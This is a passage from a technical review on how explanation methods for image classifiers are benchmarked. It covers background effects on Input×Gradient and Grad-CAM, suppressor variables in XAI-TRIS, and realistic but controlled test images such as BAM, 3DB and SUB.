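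A weakness of the patch experiment is that Kim, Seo and colleagues used the same patch in every image, so training did nothing to make the network less sensitive to changes in it. Stadium photographs differ from one another, so training does penalise a classifier whose answers change with the photograph. But training only has to make the answers right, and a small gradient on each of several thousand pixels rarely changes an answer.

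Grad-CAM loses attribution to the surroundings because its maps are coarse, whatever the background looks like. The SMERF classifiers for complex rules have four convolutional layers that each halve the width and height, so the last feature maps are only about 4 by 4 cells, and each cell covers roughly 16 by 16 pixels of the image. Even if Grad-CAM marks a single cell that contains a whole 10-by-10 box, the box covers only 100 of the 256 marked pixels, or 39%. The classifiers for simple rules have one fewer layer and so allow finer maps, which may explain some of Grad-CAM's drop from simple to complex rules.

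### Why a black background favours some methods

Input×Gradient gives pixel i the value

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Kim and colleagues scale pixel values to the range 0 to 1, so xᵢ is zero for a black pixel, and the product of xᵢ and the gradient is zero however large the gradient is. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives black pixels zero, because it multiplies its integral by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is 0 − 0.

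The two methods are closely related. According to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they give identical results with a zero baseline if the network is nonnegatively homogeneous, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles the output.

For example, suppose a classifier has a gradient of 1 on each pixel of a white 10-by-10 box and 0.03 on every other pixel, regardless of the background. The noise in SMERF has an average brightness of about 0.29, the midpoint of its range of 0 to 150 out of 255. Suppose also that the photographs have an average brightness of 0.5.

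| Background | Average brightness | Box's share, plain gradient | Box's share, Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 45% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.29 | 45% | 74% |
| Photograph | 0.5 | 45% | 63% |

Input×Gradient's score falls by more than a third from the first row to the last, although the classifier is equally sensitive to the background in all three rows. It also scores lower on photographs than on noise, but only because this photograph is brighter. The methods in SMERF generally scored lower on photographs too.

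Kim and colleagues didn't test whether this advantage influenced the ranking in SMERF, so its influence is only an inference. The success of LRP-Epsilon under Simple-FR is consistent with it. Kim, Seo and colleagues point out that LRP-Epsilon is equivalent to Input×Gradient in networks that use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, and the SMERF classifiers use ReLU in every layer but the last. In the earlier version of the experiment, SmoothGrad, which doesn't multiply by the pixel values, was one of two methods that failed on simple rules, but the plain gradient doesn't multiply by them either, and it passed. That version isn't a clean test of the idea because it used the overlap measure, which ignores weak leakage.

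Brightness can't explain the whole drop on photographs. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM also scored far below 0.5, and neither multiplies its result by pixel brightness, which is zero on a black background.

Some evidence also comes from another dataset, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in white on black. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), Integrated Gradients did best on MNIST in a test that blacks out the pixels a method ranks lowest and measures how much the output changes. The paper suggests that Integrated Gradients may benefit from images with purely black and white pixels, a property that ImageNet photographs lack. The likely reason is that Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, and blacking out those pixels changes nothing.

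The advantage becomes a handicap if the relevant object is black. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, placed black squares on 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier to detect the squares, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. They then explained the classifier with Rectified Gradient, which Kim, Seo and colleagues had proposed to reduce noise. The method's last step multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's value, so every pixel in the squares scored exactly zero. Without this step, the method highlighted the squares correctly.

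Rescaling the pixel values doesn't solve the problem. If they run from −0.5 to 0.5, zero is medium grey, and Brocki and Chung found that Rectified Gradient then suppressed the plumage of great grey owls. They also address the argument that multiplying by the input gives cleaner maps when the target is bright, replying that such knowledge about the target belongs in the model. White objects on black are the ideal case for methods that multiply by the input, since they multiply by 1 on every object and by 0 everywhere else.

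Running Integrated Gradients on the black images with other baselines would show how much of its score depends on the background. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* describes a suitable variant, Expected Gradients, which averages over baselines drawn from the dataset, so no single colour automatically gets zero attribution.

### One map, two benchmarks

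Single deletion doesn't measure attribution on the background, so even weak attribution there can make a method fail in SMERF without affecting its single-deletion score. For example, suppose an image of 4,096 pixels shows an object with five parts of 100 pixels each. An attribution map gives the pixels in these parts values of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the parts rank in the same order by how much the logit drops when each is removed on its own. In the table, only the attribution on the 3,596 background pixels varies.

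| Attribution per background pixel | Total on the parts | Total on the background | Share on the parts (SMERF) | Single deletion (FunnyBirds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 180 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 360 | 45% | 1.0 |

The overlap measure, like single deletion, wouldn't detect the leakage, because the 500 highest values still lie on the object. Kim and colleagues report only shares for the stadium photographs, so we can't tell whether the highest-valued pixels moved to the background or stayed on the object while thousands of weak background pixels made up more of the total.

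Which score is more useful depends on the question. Someone asking whether a classifier relied more on the beak or the tail can ignore faint attribution across the background, but it is a problem for someone asking whether the classifier used the background at all.

Single deletion is sensitive to leakage onto the object itself. Suppose a beak of 20 pixels has a total attribution of 40 and wings of 300 pixels have 30. If every pixel gains 0.1, the beak rises to 42 and the wings to 60, so the wings now rank above the beak. Hesse and colleagues also widen the outline of each part slightly to include its edges, which adds a thin strip of background to the sums. A realistic background could therefore affect their scores slightly, and patterned feathers could affect them more.

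The treatment of negative values also makes a difference. Hesse and colleagues add up positive and negative attributions within each part, so noise tends to cancel. If the 300 wing pixels each get 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the sum will usually be within 2 or 3 of zero, while the absolute values add up to 30. Kim and colleagues state that the shares of the relevant and irrelevant objects can't exceed 1 in total. This holds only if no pixel counts as negative, so noise in SMERF can't cancel.

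The benchmarks also summarise their results differently. FunnyBirds averages over all test images, so a method that fails on a few kinds of background could keep nearly the same score. SMERF's worst-case scores would reveal that failure. The networks were also trained differently. Kim and colleagues trained small networks on 16,000 to 150,000 of their own images, whereas the FunnyBirds networks had already been trained on ImageNet photographs.

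Neither team reports a result that would allow a direct comparison, such as single deletion on the stadium images or the share of attribution that falls on birds in front of photographs.

### What pasted letters leave untested

The stadium images combine real photographs with flat white letters and boxes that have no shading or shadows and don't belong in the scene. The experiment tests the effect of a more complicated background. It doesn't test object texture, which Hesse and colleagues had included in their trial, or lighting that affects both object and background. All the photographs also show the same type of place.

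White shapes can be harder to see when pasted onto photographs. A white letter stands out anywhere on a black background but can nearly disappear against a pale sky, and a small white box may resemble a floodlight or a base. This may be why accuracy fell to 0.93 on two of the rules.

It also casts some doubt on the ground truth, which includes only the objects themselves. A white box on a pale background is visible only where its edges contrast with their surroundings, so the pixels just outside the box are useful to the classifier. On a black background, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients assign those pixels zero, which doesn't lower their scores. On a photograph, the two methods can highlight those pixels. This may accurately reflect what the classifier used, but SMERF counts it as attribution in the wrong place.

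## When the classifier needs the background: correlated noise and suppressor variables

A background that carries no information about the label can still help a good classifier. If it contains the same noise as the object, the classifier can subtract that noise. Hesse and colleagues, however, expect a trained network to ignore such backgrounds, and Kim, Seo and colleagues found some attribution on them and treated it as noise.

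### Two pixels with the same noise

Suppose an image has only two pixels,

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

where s is the label signal, +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and d is noise that affects both pixels equally, such as a change in the light. The second pixel is independent of the label, so a classifier that sees only x₂ can do no better than guess. If d varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of 3, a classifier that sees only x₁ is right about 63% of the time. A classifier that sees both can compute

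f = x₁ − x₂ = s

and is always right. To do so, it has to give x₂ a weight of −1, as large in size as the weight of x₁.

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use this example to show that an input can have a large weight without carrying any information about the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A classifier then needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object partly covering the target could play the same role in photographs.

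The best weight for the suppressor depends on how closely the noise in the two pixels matches. Let the noise have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c. Subtracting k times x₂ from x₁ leaves noise with a variance of

σ₁² − 2kcσ₁σ₂ + k²σ₂²

This variance is smallest at k = cσ₁/σ₂, where it equals σ₁²(1 − c²). With a correlation of 0.8, the subtraction removes 64% of the variance. If the noise in the two pixels is independent, c is zero, so k is zero and the best classifier ignores x₂.

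In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive the same ratio of weights for normally distributed noise. They point out that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative input's. This happens when x₂ contains only a faint copy of the noise, which the classifier has to amplify before subtracting.

The classifier x₁ − x₂ gives the same output for every value of d, even though it depends heavily on the second pixel. A stable output across backgrounds therefore doesn't prove that the background pixels are irrelevant to the classifier.

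### How explanation methods treat the second pixel

Take an image with s = 1 and d = 3, so that x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Input×Gradient | 4 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 4 | −3 |
| Drop in output after setting the pixel to zero | 4 | −3 |
| Counterfactual: smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.5 | +0.5 |
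| Pattern: covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

Input×Gradient gives x₂, the uninformative pixel, three sevenths of the absolute attribution. In an image of the other class with the same noise, x₁ is 2 and x₂ gets three fifths, more than the informative pixel x₁. If d is zero, x₂ is black and gets no attribution, although the classifier is the same.

Only Pattern, the last method in the table, gives x₂ zero. It measures how each input varies with the classifier's output across the training data. Since x₂ varies with d and the output varies with s, their covariance is zero.

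Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a range of methods on their version of this problem. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all give the suppressor some importance when the noise is correlated. The few methods that give it zero, including Pattern, all use statistics of the training data as well as the classifier. Using those statistics doesn't guarantee a zero, however, because a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between inputs still gives the suppressor a nonzero value.

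Deletion tests give higher scores to explanations that mark the suppressor as important. Setting x₂ to zero leaves the classifier with only x₁, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 63%. Wilming and colleagues show that pixel flipping, a common deletion test, also assigns importance to the suppressor.

### Tetrominoes on three backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested explanation methods on images that contain suppressors by design. The images measure 64 by 64 pixels and show tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, a paper on a benchmarking platform that includes this dataset, give the formula for most of the images as

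x = α · R(H(a)) + (1 − α) · G(η)

Here a is the image of the shape, and H blurs its edges slightly. R moves and rotates the shape in one of the tasks and does nothing in the others. The background starts as white noise η, an independent random value for every pixel, which G either leaves unchanged or smooths. A third type of background replaces G(η) with a greyscale crop of an ImageNet photograph. The shape and background are scaled to the same overall magnitude before they are added, so the signal strength α determines how visible the shape is.

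There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background's pixel values instead of being an addition to them.
- In the third task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, and each is added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether both have the same sign.

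The four tasks, each with three backgrounds, make twelve datasets. The classifiers are logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network. Clark, Wilming and Haufe applied sixteen explanation methods. The ground truth is the set of pixels in the shapes. In the first two tasks it includes the positions of both the T and the L, because a missing L is as informative as a visible T.

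Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues, who generated new images with the same recipe, used a smoothing filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The noise in two pixels then has a correlation of about 0.94 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.78 at a distance of 10. A pixel just outside the T therefore has almost the same noise as a pixel inside it, but none of the signal, much like x₂. In white noise, neighbouring pixels are independent, so the classifier can't use them to cancel the noise.

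This only works if the background shows through the shape. The white letters in SMERF cover the stadium photographs completely, so their pixels contain no noise to subtract, and something else must explain the lower scores there. Suppression and realism are separate properties. Smoothed noise looks nothing like a photograph but still creates suppressors, and a plain render might too. For example, FunnyBirds varies the lighting at random, so the brightness of the surroundings could help a classifier judge the colour of a wing.

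### Signs of noise cancellation

The classifiers' accuracy suggests that they cancel the noise. In *XAI-TRIS*, logistic regression reaches 100.0% accuracy on smoothed noise at a signal strength of 0.02, but only 89.7% on white noise at the higher strength of 0.03. A weighted sum of pixels can do this well only on the linear task.

This is surprising given the generation formula. On white noise at 0.03, the best possible classifier would be right about 92% of the time, so 89.7% is close to the limit. On smoothed noise at 0.02, a classifier that simply compared the average brightness at the two shape positions would be right only about 53% of the time, because averaging removes little of the noise that neighbouring pixels share.

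To reach 100%, logistic regression has to subtract the shared noise. The pixels around the shapes are the obvious place to find that noise, but the blurred rim of each shape may also help. The signal is weaker at the rim than at the centre, so comparing the two would cancel some of the noise. The ground truth includes most of the rim, so using it this way wouldn't count as an error.

### Scores and edge detectors

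*EXACT* describes three ways to score an attribution map. Precision is the overlap measure from SMERF, and importance mass accuracy is the share of the attribution that falls on the shapes. The third score uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least effort needed to move the attribution onto the ground truth. Effort here is the amount moved times the distance it moves.

Attribution to suppressors lowers mass accuracy much more than the earth mover's score, because the most useful suppressors lie close to the shape. If a map put all its attribution outside the shape, 5 pixels from where it belongs, its mass accuracy would be 0. Its earth mover's score would still be about 0.94, since 5 pixels is a small fraction of the image's diagonal.

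*XAI-TRIS* presents its results as box plots without a table. As Clark, Wilming and colleagues summarise them, explanation methods scored lower because they highlighted suppressors, and many did little or no better than random maps. Some also scored worse than edge detectors, which are filters that mark abrupt changes in brightness without using the classifier.

Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filters' success to the sharp outlines of the tetrominoes. On smoothed noise, these outlines are the only sharp edges in the image, whereas white noise changes abruptly everywhere. In the paper's examples, the filters keep up with the best methods only for moved and rotated shapes on smoothed noise. If an edge detector scores high, the correct answer is easy to find without knowing anything about the classifier.

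The edge filters lost this advantage on a more complex background. Gjølbye and colleagues also used slices of real brain scans with artificial lesions, where the classifier had to distinguish round lesions from irregular ones. With Integrated Gradients, 10.6% of the attribution fell on the lesions, compared with 5.0% for the Sobel filter and 4.4% for the Laplace filter.

### Why the backgrounds are hard to compare

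The signal strength in *XAI-TRIS* differs between backgrounds, so comparing the explanation scores doesn't isolate the effect of the background. In the linear task, the shape is about a third fainter on smoothed noise than on white noise, which could lower the scores by itself. This doesn't affect the argument from accuracy, since the fainter shape should have made classification harder. The ImageNet crops contain edges and textures as well as correlated pixels, so a low score on them could come from any of these.

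Gjølbye and colleagues ran experiments that allow a fairer comparison. They tested white and smoothed noise at signal strengths from 0.1 to 0.9, tuned each explanation method's settings separately, and used only classifiers with at least 90% accuracy.

Gjølbye and colleagues also introduced PatternLocal, which applies the idea behind Pattern to individual images. It first fits a simple linear model around the image, as LIME does, then measures how each pixel varies with that model's output across similar training images. In an example with three inputs, they proved that PatternLocal assigns the suppressor an importance of exactly zero, even though the class depends on an interaction between the other two inputs.

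PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR task and on moved and rotated shapes, except that the edge filters did as well or better on moved and rotated shapes against smoothed noise. In the example maps, however, Gjølbye and colleagues found its advantage clearest on white noise, where there are no suppressors to remove. At least part of the improvement must therefore have another cause, which may be that using the training images makes the maps less noisy. This makes PatternLocal's better scores weaker evidence that the other methods do badly because of suppressors.

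### Is attribution to a suppressor an error?

*XAI-TRIS* treats all attribution outside the shapes as false. Haufe and colleagues defend this view in general terms, arguing that popular methods can't reliably answer the questions people have because these methods "systematically attribute importance to input features that are independent of the prediction target". They want explanations to assign importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the label (the statistical association property). This requirement builds on the definition of importance in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).

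Their main argument is that explanations can mislead the people who use them. A researcher who sees that age is important for predicting a disease may look for a link between the two that doesn't exist. A regulator may find that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex and conclude that it discriminates. But the model may use sex only to remove differences between the sexes from another input, which makes its output less dependent on sex.

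Haufe and colleagues also question whether a classifier like x₁ − x₂ "uses" the suppressor. The classifier's output is statistically independent of x₂, and changing the noise at its source changes both pixels but not the output.

The opposing view is that an explanation should describe whatever the classifier does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, calls an attribution faithful if it "reports what the model actually does", even if a person would judge the image differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one test of faithfulness, which checks whether the attribution given to a set of features is proportional to the change in the output when baseline values replace those features.

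By this standard, −3 is the right value for x₂, since setting that pixel to zero raises the output from 1 to 4. A value of zero would hide a weakness in the classifier. If dirt on the lens darkened only the second pixel, the classifier would make mistakes, and an engineer would want to know which pixel to check.

Both sides are right about the change they have in mind. Changing d affects both pixels but not the output, while changing only x₂ alters the output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly argues that the choice between two versions of the Shapley value depends on the application. Haufe and colleagues partly agree, writing that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model actually uses and that no single explanation can serve every purpose.

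The second view is more convincing if the purpose is to find out what a classifier relied on. In logistic regression, a nonzero weight on a pixel outside the T means that the classifier's output depends on that pixel. A low score in *XAI-TRIS* can therefore mean either that a method correctly marked pixels the classifier uses to cancel noise, or that it wrongly marked pixels with hardly any effect on the output.

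Clark, Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They write that the classifier should ideally learn only the shapes, but that in practice classifiers also use suppressors. Their evidence that classifiers use suppressors is the explanations themselves. But if the explanations correctly show that the classifier uses the suppressor pixels, those pixels aren't false positives in a description of the classifier.

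### The XOR problem and the need for causal knowledge

In the XOR task, each shape is added and subtracted equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. The statistical association property, applied pixel by pixel, would therefore rule out every pixel, including those in the shapes that the benchmark uses as ground truth.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that judging each feature alone misses such interactions. But judging features together again assigns importance to the suppressor x₂, because x₂ helps predict the label once x₁ is known. They address this by using knowledge of how the variables are causally related.

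Martin and Haufe illustrate this with blood glucose, which in their example rises with both diabetes and the carbohydrates in a patient's breakfast. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a lot are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast already explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a big breakfast negative importance, as if it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe instead calculate how much information breakfast would provide about diabetes if someone set the glucose level from outside. Diabetes would then no longer influence the reading, so breakfast would provide no information about it and gets zero importance.

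This calculation requires a correct causal diagram. Someone who makes an artificial image can draw one because they decided which elements depend on the label and which share a source of noise. For photographs, the diagram would have to come from outside knowledge. Suppressors are therefore a reason to use more complicated backgrounds, but also to keep control over how those backgrounds are generated.

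### Suppression or salience?

Attribution on an uninformative region may have a simpler cause than noise cancellation. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether methods mark such regions mainly because they stand out visually. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark, and trained convolutional networks on three versions of the data:

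- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the label but could act as a suppressor.
- In the third version, no image had it.

They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. The confounded networks' AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. The balanced networks stayed at about 0.89 on all three kinds of test images. So only the confounded networks relied on the watermark as a clue to the class.

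Clark, Oliveira and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every test image with and without the watermark. Pixels in the watermark area received about twice the image's average attribution when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced group accounted for only 2% to 3%.

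The networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most attribution. If suppression were the main cause, the balanced networks should have given it much more than those networks did. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues conclude that attribution mainly follows visually prominent structures in the test image and is largely independent of what the network has learned.

The small difference between the confounded and balanced networks is strong evidence that these maps are bad at showing whether a feature serves as a clue, but weaker evidence that the maps don't depend on the network. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, so these networks were sensitive to watermarks, and attribution on the watermark may be partly correct for them. The paired images could be used to check this directly by comparing the attribution on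 each watermark with the change in the logit that the watermark causes.

Some of the effect also comes from how the images encode brightness. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 0 as the brightest value and 1 as the darkest, which leaves the pictures themselves unchanged. Gradient SHAP and LRP-Epsilon then gave the bright watermark area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did so for the confounded and balanced networks. Methods that multiply by the pixel value would behave this way, for the same reason that they give a black background zero attribution. The other two methods still highlighted the watermark.

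Salience could also explain part of the low scores on smoothed noise, because the noise has large, prominent bright and dark patches. Logistic regression can help separate the effect of salience from what the classifier learned, because its gradient consists of the learned weights and is the same for every image. The appearance of a test image can't affect this gradient, so any gradient attribution outside the shapes must come from the learned weights. With Input×Gradient, the weights and the bright patches both contribute to the attribution.

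Clark, Oliveira and colleagues warn that benchmarks can overrate explanation methods if the relevant structures stand out, and they call for informative features that blend into the background. In the extreme case of a lone white box on black, the image itself would get a perfect score as an explanation. Adding an equally conspicuous but irrelevant object, such as the second box in SMERF or the other solids in CLEVR-XAI, prevents this even on a plain background.

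## The case for images that are both realistic and controlled

A test image can contain real scenery and still have a known correct explanation, as long as its maker controls the element that the classification depends on. The rest can come from a photograph or a generative model. Researchers have tried this with pasted objects, 3D models in photographed surroundings, generated birds, and patterns hidden in ordinary photographs. Each technique gives up a different part of the control that a plain render offers.

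### Dogs in bamboo forests

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other photographs. Their dataset, BAM, combines ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images. The object appears at a random position and is between a third and half the size of the scene. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained one of the ten objects.

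Every image has an object label and a scene label. Yang and Kim trained one classifier to predict the object and another to predict the scene, then removed either the object or the scene from the images to check what each classifier depended on. With ten classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 10%.

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
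| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Yang and Kim assume only that a dog matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, which the table supports. They don't claim that the irrelevant element should get an attribution of exactly zero. Their model contrast score is the object's average attribution for the object classifier minus its average attribution for the scene classifier. If a method gives the dog's pixels an average of 0.6 for the object classifier and 0.2 for the scene classifier, its score is 0.4. A method that highlights the dog for both classifiers merely because it stands out scores close to zero. This comparison addresses the problem that Clark, Oliveira and colleagues later found with watermarks.

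The input dependence rate, which needs only the scene classifier, is the share of images in which a region gets less attribution when it contains the pasted object than when it shows the original scenery. Random maps score about 50%. The justification is that removing the object raised the classifier's confidence in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly. But removing a dog also uncovers more bamboo, so the dog itself may have lowered the classifier's confidence, or it may only have hidden part of the scene.

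To measure the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it hardly changed any of the classifier's logits. They then counted how often the attribution in the region it covered changed by less than 10%.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast score of the attribution maps. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, kept outlining the dog even when the dog hardly mattered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on input dependence. In over 80% of images, most of the other methods gave the adjusted dog much more attribution than the original scenery, although the dog had almost no effect on the output. The plain gradient did well on both input tests but had a low contrast score, so the ranking again depends on the measure.

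Composites also let researchers vary how closely an element is linked to the label. Yang and Kim trained ten more scene classifiers. The training images had dogs only in bamboo forests for the first classifier, in two kinds of scene for the second, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% for the first classifier, but only from 95% to 93% for the last. The drop was 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six kinds of scene, and at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. Grad-CAM's attribution on the dog followed this trend closely, while the other attribution maps changed much less.

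### What pasting costs

Cut-out objects are often of poor quality. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) extended BAM to 100 kinds of scene and found that many objects were tiny, unrecognisable fragments. They kept only those that an object detector recognised on a black background, which left enough usable examples for 53 of the 80 kinds of object.

On BAM, Grad-CAM did about as well as the plain gradient on input dependence. On the larger dataset, with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM gave the irrelevant object more attribution than the scenery it covered in 9.0% of images, compared with 0.5% for the plain gradient. With a VGG16, the figures were 19.6% and 0.6%. Li and colleagues also saw rankings change with the settings used for the same type of network, and they doubt that a ranking from either dataset carries over to others. If two sets of composites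 made the same way can produce different rankings, a new ranking on photorealistic images wouldn't prove that realism caused the change.

Another problem with Grad-CAM's contrast score is that its ranking depends on how attribution to the object is measured. When Li and colleagues replaced the average attribution on the object with the object's share of the map's total attribution, much like the main score in SMERF, Grad-CAM fell from first to last of five methods on ResNet-50. Its map has only 7 by 7 cells here, so it spills over the object's outline.

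Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, object that BAM images look artificial and that a dog in a bamboo forest might confuse people. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, add that the images make it easy to suspect the background. Both objections concern studies that test whether an explanation helps people discover what a classifier relies on. If participants suspect the background from the start, their suspicion didn't come from the explanation. The researchers therefore rendered abstract animals made of blocks.

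An automatic score doesn't depend on what people suspect, but pasting may also affect the classifier. A pasted dog's sharp outline and mismatched lighting could make it easier for the classifier to detect or ignore than a dog photographed in the scene. Every training image in BAM's main set contains a pasted object, so the presence of a sharp outline can't by itself reveal the class, but it could still make the explanation task easier than it would be on real photographs.

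### Shapes on crowded pages

The *Where's Waldo?* composites of Domeniconi and colleagues avoid the problem of bad cut-outs because they use drawn shapes, which have exact outlines. Each shape has a random colour, size, angle and position. Some are very small, to challenge methods that produce coarse maps.

The test pages are different from the training pages, so the networks' accuracy of around 99% can't come from memorising particular pages. This accuracy shows that they recognise the shapes in front of scenery they have never seen.

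Domeniconi and colleagues used these images mainly to check the scores that researchers apply to photographs, where there is no ground truth. One such score, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the attribution map and measures how much the probability of the class falls. A map that marks every pixel as fully important hides nothing and gets a perfect score. ROAD alters the pixels in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and compares the resulting probabilities. Domeniconi and colleagues' own score, ARCC, combines ROAD with a measure that rewards maps for marking little of the image and another that rewards them for staying similar when the explanation method runs again on the masked image.

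Across ten explanation methods and four networks, Average Drop followed the ground truth least closely of the scores tested, both on the crowded *Waldo* composites and on the plain FunnyBirds renders. ARCC followed it most closely on the composites but tied with ROAD for first on FunnyBirds.

The change at the top of the ranking may have nothing to do with the backgrounds, because the two datasets use different measures of agreement with the ground truth. On the composites, Domeniconi and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the map and the true mask, which depends on the size of the attribution values. ARCC also depends on the size of the values, but ROAD does not. When the team raised the values of one map to the power of 1/8, which makes weak attribution look much stronger, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

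These composites are cluttered but unrealistic because they consist of flat figures placed on drawings. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset lacks the variety of objects and textures in natural scenes, and they plan to add it.

### 3D models in photographed surroundings

A renderer can make the lighting on an object match its surroundings. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2022) presents software for finding the conditions under which a vision system fails. The user supplies 3D models and surroundings and chooses what may vary, such as pose, zoom, background, lighting or surface texture. The software renders the combinations, runs a classifier on the images and records the results. Its 408 photographed environments also light the object.

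Leclerc and colleagues mostly examined a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs, without retraining it on renders. This is an advantage over SMERF and FunnyBirds, which need specially trained classifiers. Their results also show that objects on a plain background aren't always easy to recognise. In simple poses on white, the network recognised the lemon and the baseball every time but the mug only 13.4% of the time, although it classified 42% of ImageNet's mug photographs correctly. The particular 3D model of the mug may partly explain this difference.

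The network did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, and Leclerc and colleagues suspected that it relied on the coffee that mugs in ImageNet usually contain. To test this, they filled the 3D mug with different mixtures of coffee, milk and water. The prediction stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and the network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. A correct explanation should give the liquid some importance wherever it changes the output. This intervention provides the same kind of ground truth as removing beaks and tails in FunnyBirds, but with near-photographic images and an existing classifier.

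To check that such findings aren't artefacts of rendering, Leclerc and colleagues recreated some of the scenes with real objects in a studio room for which they had a 3D model. For each object, they chose five renders that the network had classified correctly and five that it had got wrong, then photographed the object in the same positions using a phone app. In 85% of cases, the network was right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. If the renders had no predictive value, the agreement would be about 50%, because the network had classified half of the chosen renders correctly.

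Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, and Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more precise surface textures might help. The check covered only one room, so it doesn't validate the 408 other environments. It also compares only whether the answers were correct. A network could be right about a mug in both images but rely on the handle in one and the table in the other, and an explanation benchmark would need it to rely on the same features in both.

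The main difficulty is obtaining 3D models, which requires artists or careful scanning. Leclerc and colleagues had models for only 16 ImageNet classes. Their scenes mostly combine one object with a background, and they note that fully realistic scenes may need more than one object and a background.

They didn't test explanation methods, but their software could be used for a comparison that the dispute over FunnyBirds and SMERF lacks. Someone could render the same mug in the same pose on a white background and in all 408 environments, measure the effect of removing the handle in each image, and check whether the explanations change more than that effect does.

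### Generated birds with one unusual feature

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to make *SUB*, a set of 38,400 bird images, each showing one attribute that the bird's species doesn't have, such as a yellow crown on a blue jay.

Concept bottleneck models first predict named attributes, such as "yellow crown", and then use only those predictions to choose the class. The predicted attributes serve as the explanation. But the standard training on CUB, the bird photographs that FunnyBirds imitates, gives every image of a species the same list of attributes. A network could therefore recognise a blue jay and predict the listed crown colour without using the crown in the image. Ordinary test photographs can't reveal this, because the list is usually right.

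Prompts alone often failed, and the generator drew a normal blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images together from the same initial noise. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown and the other for any bird with a yellow crown, which is easier to draw. At each step, the generator predicts the noise to remove from each image. For element i of the first image, the method uses

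(aᵢ + bᵢ) / 2 if |aᵢ − bᵢ| is among the smallest η of all differences, and aᵢ otherwise

where a and b are the two noise predictions. The second image follows the same rule with a and b swapped. The share η starts at 1, so that both images develop identically, and later falls according to

η = ((t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min))¹⁰
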